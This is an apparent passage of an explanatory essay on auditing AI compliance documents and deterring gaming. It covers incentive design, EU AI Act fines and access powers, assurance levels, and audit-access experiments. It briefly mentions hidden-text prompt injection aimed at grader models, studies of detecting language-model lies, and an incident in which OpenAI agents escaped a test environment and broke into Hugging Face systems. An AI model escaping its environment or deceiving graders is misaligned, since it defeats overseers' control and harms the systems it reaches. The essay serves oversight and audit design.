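Hardt and colleagues' model treats every change as gaming, but a child who reads the new books may learn something. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) study when a scoring rule leads people to improve. In their main example, a teacher sees a student's test and homework marks but not how the student earned them. With their illustrative numbers, and if marks rise in proportion to effort, an hour of work earns the following.

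| One hour spent | Test points | Homework points |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating on the test | 3 | 0 |
| Studying | 2 | 2 |
| Copying homework | 0 | 3 |

If only the test counts, the student earns the most points by cheating. If both marks count equally, the student studies, because an hour of studying earns 4 points and an hour of either kind of cheating earns 3. Studying raises both marks at once, although it is not the fastest way to raise either one.

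To replace an hour of studying, the student would need 40 minutes of cheating on the test and 40 minutes of copying, or 80 minutes in total. If cheating and copying each earned 5 points an hour, the replacement would take only 48 minutes, and no choice of weights could make the student put all their effort into studying. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove more generally that if some rule that rewards higher marks can produce the desired effort, a weighted sum of the marks can too.

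The result suggests that an audit should make faking a practice cost at least as much as adopting it. Suppose an auditor scores both a company's document and a sample of its records, and a real practice costing EUR 200,000 earns a point on each. A paragraph falsely describing the practice costs EUR 500, so forging the records would have to cost at least EUR 199,500. Grading a second document instead of the records would hardly help, because faking it would cost the company only another EUR 500.

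The weights also affect whether gaming is worthwhile. A paragraph costs a four-hundredth as much as the practice, so if the document carries more than a four-hundredth of the total weight, an organisation gains more marks for its money by writing paragraphs. At these invented prices, almost the whole score has to come from the records to make the practice the better value. A real regulator wouldn't know the cost of forgery, and Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that the evaluator knows how effort turns into marks. Still, the auditor should give the most weight to whatever is hardest to fake.

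### Publishing the rubric, hiding the checks

Publishing the rubric gives companies fair notice of the criteria they should work towards, and it lets a rejected company show that the auditor misapplied one. The argument for keeping the rubric secret is that companies then have less opportunity to rehearse.

Both teams doubt that secrecy will last. Hardt and colleagues point out that information about a rule may leak, and that outsiders can often infer the rule from its decisions. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that secrecy favours insiders who know how the system works. In AI auditing, those insiders could be companies that hire former auditors, or the vendor of the grader's model. In the null-model experiments, hiding only the prompt barely protected the grader.

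A regulator could also reveal only part of a rule. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) studies a judge who truthfully narrows down the possible rules without naming the real one. Choosing what to reveal is computationally hard if people's prior beliefs can take any form, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) also drops the assumption that people fully understand the rule or how their own actions affect what it measures.

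A sensible approach is to publish what counts as compliance and what evidence the company needs, but to hide the grader's model, the exact prompt and the choice of claims to check. Knowing the hidden parts would not help an honest company behave better. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for leading AI developers. It recommends that auditors apply predefined criteria but run private tests, and that companies promise not to view, keep or train on the test questions without the auditor's consent. It also recommends keeping records good enough for another auditor or an oversight body to repeat the work, which would preserve some accountability for the hidden parts.

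### Limits on repeated submissions

A company learns something from every verdict. Suppose a hidden threshold, such as a minimum number of tests, lies at one of 100 levels. A company that receives only "pass" or "fail" can halve the range with each submission and find the threshold in seven. After three submissions, 12 or 13 levels remain. Numerical scores would reveal more, especially with decimals.

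A regulator could therefore allow one submission and one correction, and keep the score secret. It should still give reasons for a failure, because an honest company needs them to fix the fault. It should also keep both versions, and if the second scores much higher without new evidence, a person should compare them.

The limit on attempts has to cover all auditors together, or a company can go from one to the next until it passes. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms to prevent this. They would let companies correct factual errors in draft findings at set points, with each response recorded. A company could still test its documents privately on a copy of the grader, so limits work best alongside checks that it can't practise for.

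### EU fines for misleading information

The EU AI Act has separate fines for providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. *Article 101* caps these fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for providers with turnover above EUR 500 million.

The Commission can fine a provider for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information if it finds that the provider did so intentionally or negligently. The same clause deals with requests for documents, so it seems to cover what a provider gives the Commission on request and not everything it publishes. A misleading model card that nobody had requested might still breach another duty in the Act.

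The maximum fine is lower for organisations that mislead national authorities, or the bodies that assess some high-risk systems, when answering a request. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter XII*, a law firm's copy of the penalty rules, gives it as EUR 7.5 million or 1% of turnover. These are the fines that would matter for most of the technical documentation that AIReg-Bench imitates.

### How likely detection has to be

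Suppose a company gains G from gaming. With probability p someone catches it, and it then loses the gain and pays a fine F. Its expected profit is

(1 − p) × G − p × F

This is negative when p is greater than G ÷ (G + F). With a gain of EUR 2 million and a fine of EUR 15 million, the threshold is 2 ÷ 17, or about 12%. The gains and the turnover in the table are invented.

| Case | Gain (EUR million) | Fine (EUR million) | p must exceed |
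|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 2 | 15 | 11.8% |
| Fine at the lower fixed maximum | 2 | 7.5 | 21.1% |
| Fine at a tenth of EUR 15 million | 2 | 1.5 | 57.1% |
| Ten times the gain | 20 | 15 | 57.1% |
| 3% of a EUR 10 billion turnover | 2 | 300 | 0.7% |
| Same turnover, much larger gain | 300 | 300 | 50.0% |

The 12% is probably too low. It assumes the Commission imposes the full EUR 15 million, although the law requires it to weigh the gravity and duration of the infringement and to keep the fine proportionate. It also assumes the company loses its gain. If the company keeps the money, p has to exceed G ÷ F, or 13.3%. And p is the probability that the Commission completes every step from suspicion to punishment. If it has a 50% chance of noticing the problem, a 50% chance of then proving intent or negligence, and a 50% chance of then imposing the fine, p is only 12.5%.

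The formula also assumes that the company knows p and cares only about its average profit. A company close to bankruptcy may gamble because it couldn't pay the fine anyway. Bad publicity discourages gaming because it adds to the harm of getting caught.

Fines work best against false facts and hidden instructions, which are the easiest to prove. The Connecticut litigant has already lost his electronic filing privileges for using hidden text. A flattering but true rewrite may break no rule. If so, the fine F is zero, and even certain detection would not deter it. The word "misleading" could cover the worst selective accounts, but a company could easily dispute whether it applied.

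#### Random checks

An auditor can reach a 12% chance of detection by checking a sample of the claims. Suppose a document contains 200 claims, five of them false, and the auditor picks claims at random. Checking five gives a 12.0% chance of finding at least one false claim, and checking 20 gives 41%. If only one claim is false, the auditor has to check 24 to reach 12%. These figures assume that the auditor recognises every false claim it checks, that the company can't guess which claims will be checked, and that a discovery leads to the fine.

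The same reasoning applies to a grader that only sorts cases for human review. If people read only the filings it flags, a company that fools it still escapes, so they have to read some of the unflagged filings too. If a reader spots gaming 80% of the time, the share of unflagged filings read must exceed 11.8% ÷ 0.8, or about 15%. With 900 unflagged filings, that is about 133. The regulator would also learn from these readings how often its grader misses something.

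### What the Commission can demand to see

The Commission has been able to request information from providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, the start date given in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 91*. It can request the documentation that the Act requires them to prepare and any other information it needs to assess compliance, according to SpringLex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*.

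Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, may evaluate a model itself instead of relying only on documents. It may do this if the information it requested is insufficient, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole EU. The Commission may also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

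*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission ask for source code, the model's weights (its parameters) and access to the infrastructure that runs it. The Commission can demand as much access to the model as the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logs that would track the evaluators' work, which stops the provider from learning the tests and preparing for them next time.

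If the Commission closes a case because of misleading information, it can reopen the case later, so a company can't treat an early success as final. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, and each investigative step restarts that period, normally up to a total of ten years. Article 93, as reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, also lets the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which could take away much of what the company gained.

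The formatting rules also help a little. A provider's reply to preliminary findings can be at most 50 pages long, and its main text must use a legible, common font of at least 12 points, so white or tiny hidden text would break the rules. But these rules cover only such replies, and evidence in annexes doesn't count towards the page limit. The Commission also treats a digital file as not received if it contains viruses, malware "or other threats", though nobody seems to have tested whether a prompt injection counts as such a threat.

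The Commission can choose whether to use these powers, so how much they deter companies depends on how often it uses them. A company that expects only document requests can still concentrate on its documents.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to verify leading AI developers' safety and security claims using non-public information. Some of the proposal's nearly fifty contributors work for organisations that assess AI models and might get more work from it. The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves.

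| Level | Typical length | Access and methods | Rough cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, some internal information | $300,000–600,000 | Any intentional concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months | Some model internals, unredacted safety cases, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Long-running concealment, sophisticated fraud |
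| AAL-3 | Several years | Full model access, authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Extremely sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Secure logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Completely new evasion methods |

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if serious investment began soon.

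The two levels that Brundage and colleagues considered achievable in the near term are thus the ones that can miss deliberate deception. AAL-2 could still deter it, because auditors reproduce some of the company's tests, interview staff about what happens in practice, and verify most or all of its safety case. This should expose many inserted phrases, and Brundage and colleagues expect it to catch companies that report only their favourable results. An audit can deter a company if the chance of catching it is high enough, but it needs much more to reassure a sceptic that no deception took place.

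The proposal would also penalise companies for hiding information. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should assume that the missing information would have counted against the company (an "adverse inference"). Otherwise, a company with something to hide might do better by refusing. Access to withheld examples changed METR's view of Anthropic's monitoring, so missing information can matter. But the auditor still has to decide which refusals are reasonable, and the proposal leaves disputes to arbitration.

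### How much access is enough

More access helps some audits more than others. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to perform three audit tasks. They varied each network's size, how much of the audited model it could access and how many queries it could make.

The first task was to estimate how differently a model treats two groups on average. More queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditing network was reasonably large, and a larger network reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. Access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The difference in treatment depends on the model's outputs, so an auditor mainly needs enough outputs to estimate it.

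The second task resembles gaming more closely. A dishonest developer receives a query but reports the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues measured how often the network ranked a manipulated response as more suspicious than an honest one, where guessing would give 0.5. With access to only the model's final yes-or-no answer, the result stayed at about 0.5 however many queries the auditor made. Access to the numerical score behind the answer raised the result by 0.08 on average, access to the last layer of internal calculations raised it by 0.06, and access to the first layer raised it by another 0.05.

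In the third task, the network had to detect lies by four open language models.

| What the auditor could see | Transcripts | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Text and word probabilities | 3,000 | 0.90 |
| The same plus one internal layer | 100 | 0.92 |
| The same plus one internal layer | 3,000 | 0.98 |

A single layer gave most of the benefit, and each further layer added 0.01 or less on average. But with the most data and full access, the average fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training to 0.67 on new kinds. More data often made this drop larger, perhaps because the network had learned peculiarities of the training lies.

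These experiments don't establish how much access the law should require. The models in the first two tasks were tiny classifiers with five inputs, the dishonest developer didn't try to fake the internal calculations, and none of the tasks involved grading a document. But the second task shows that extra queries can't replace access when what the auditor sees contains no sign of the manipulation. A grader that reads only a company's documents can have the same problem.

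Actual investigations can be much more limited. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

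### Recording how the audit was done

Readers can judge an audit only if they know the conditions under which it was done. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard record of who the auditors were, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, how the company selected and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Auditors would also justify their choices and list their assumptions and limitations.

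Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports, many by the developers themselves, from 0 to 2 on each item. The reports averaged 1.25 for describing what they evaluated, but only 0.35 for access and 0.15 for selection and payment. A reader would need the missing information to tell a thorough outside check from a company's own account. An audit that used a grader should also record the model version, the number of runs and any earlier submissions.

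These scores measure disclosure, not quality, so a report that says it had no outside review and justifies this gets full marks for that item.

### Cost, confidentiality and too few auditors

The cheapest level costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, which many small providers of high-risk systems couldn't afford. Brundage and colleagues reply that automation could lower the cost over time, and that lower levels may suit cases where an audit error would do less harm. They designed the levels for frontier developers, which can presumably pay. For other providers, random checks of a few claims are more realistic, though a regulator still needs enough staff to make the threat of a check credible.

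Confidentiality is a harder problem. Goyal and colleagues note that outsiders have used even ordinary query access to extract training data and copy a model's abilities, so companies' fears have some basis. Brundage and colleagues suggest methods that companies already use in mergers, such as isolated "clean rooms" for examining secrets and teams that can't use what they learn in other work. Auditors could also work at the company's offices on monitored devices. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested software that protects both sides' secrets during an evaluation, but only on small, non-commercial systems.

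Goyal and colleagues suggest, as a compromise, that companies provide more queries or computing power where these can replace deeper access. This could work for measuring average differences between groups, but it suits an auditor who suspects manipulation poorly. Companies with something to hide would also have the most reason to propose it.

The shortage of auditors may be the hardest objection to answer. An auditor needs expertise in AI, security and governance, and many people with that expertise own shares in the companies being audited. Brundage and colleagues suggest accreditation, teams drawn from several organisations, and extra training for academics. They would also bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit and require other team members to disclose theirs. They acknowledge that demanding more audits than the profession can supply would encourage auditors to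 do less thorough work.

More auditors won't help much if each depends on the company's goodwill for the next contract. Brundage and colleagues say that payment must not depend on the result, but they think this isn't enough while companies choose and pay their own auditors. They want progress towards other ways of paying by the end of 2026. Until payment changes, an auditor that finds gaming may lose a client. This gives it a reason to look less hard, which lowers p for every company it audits.
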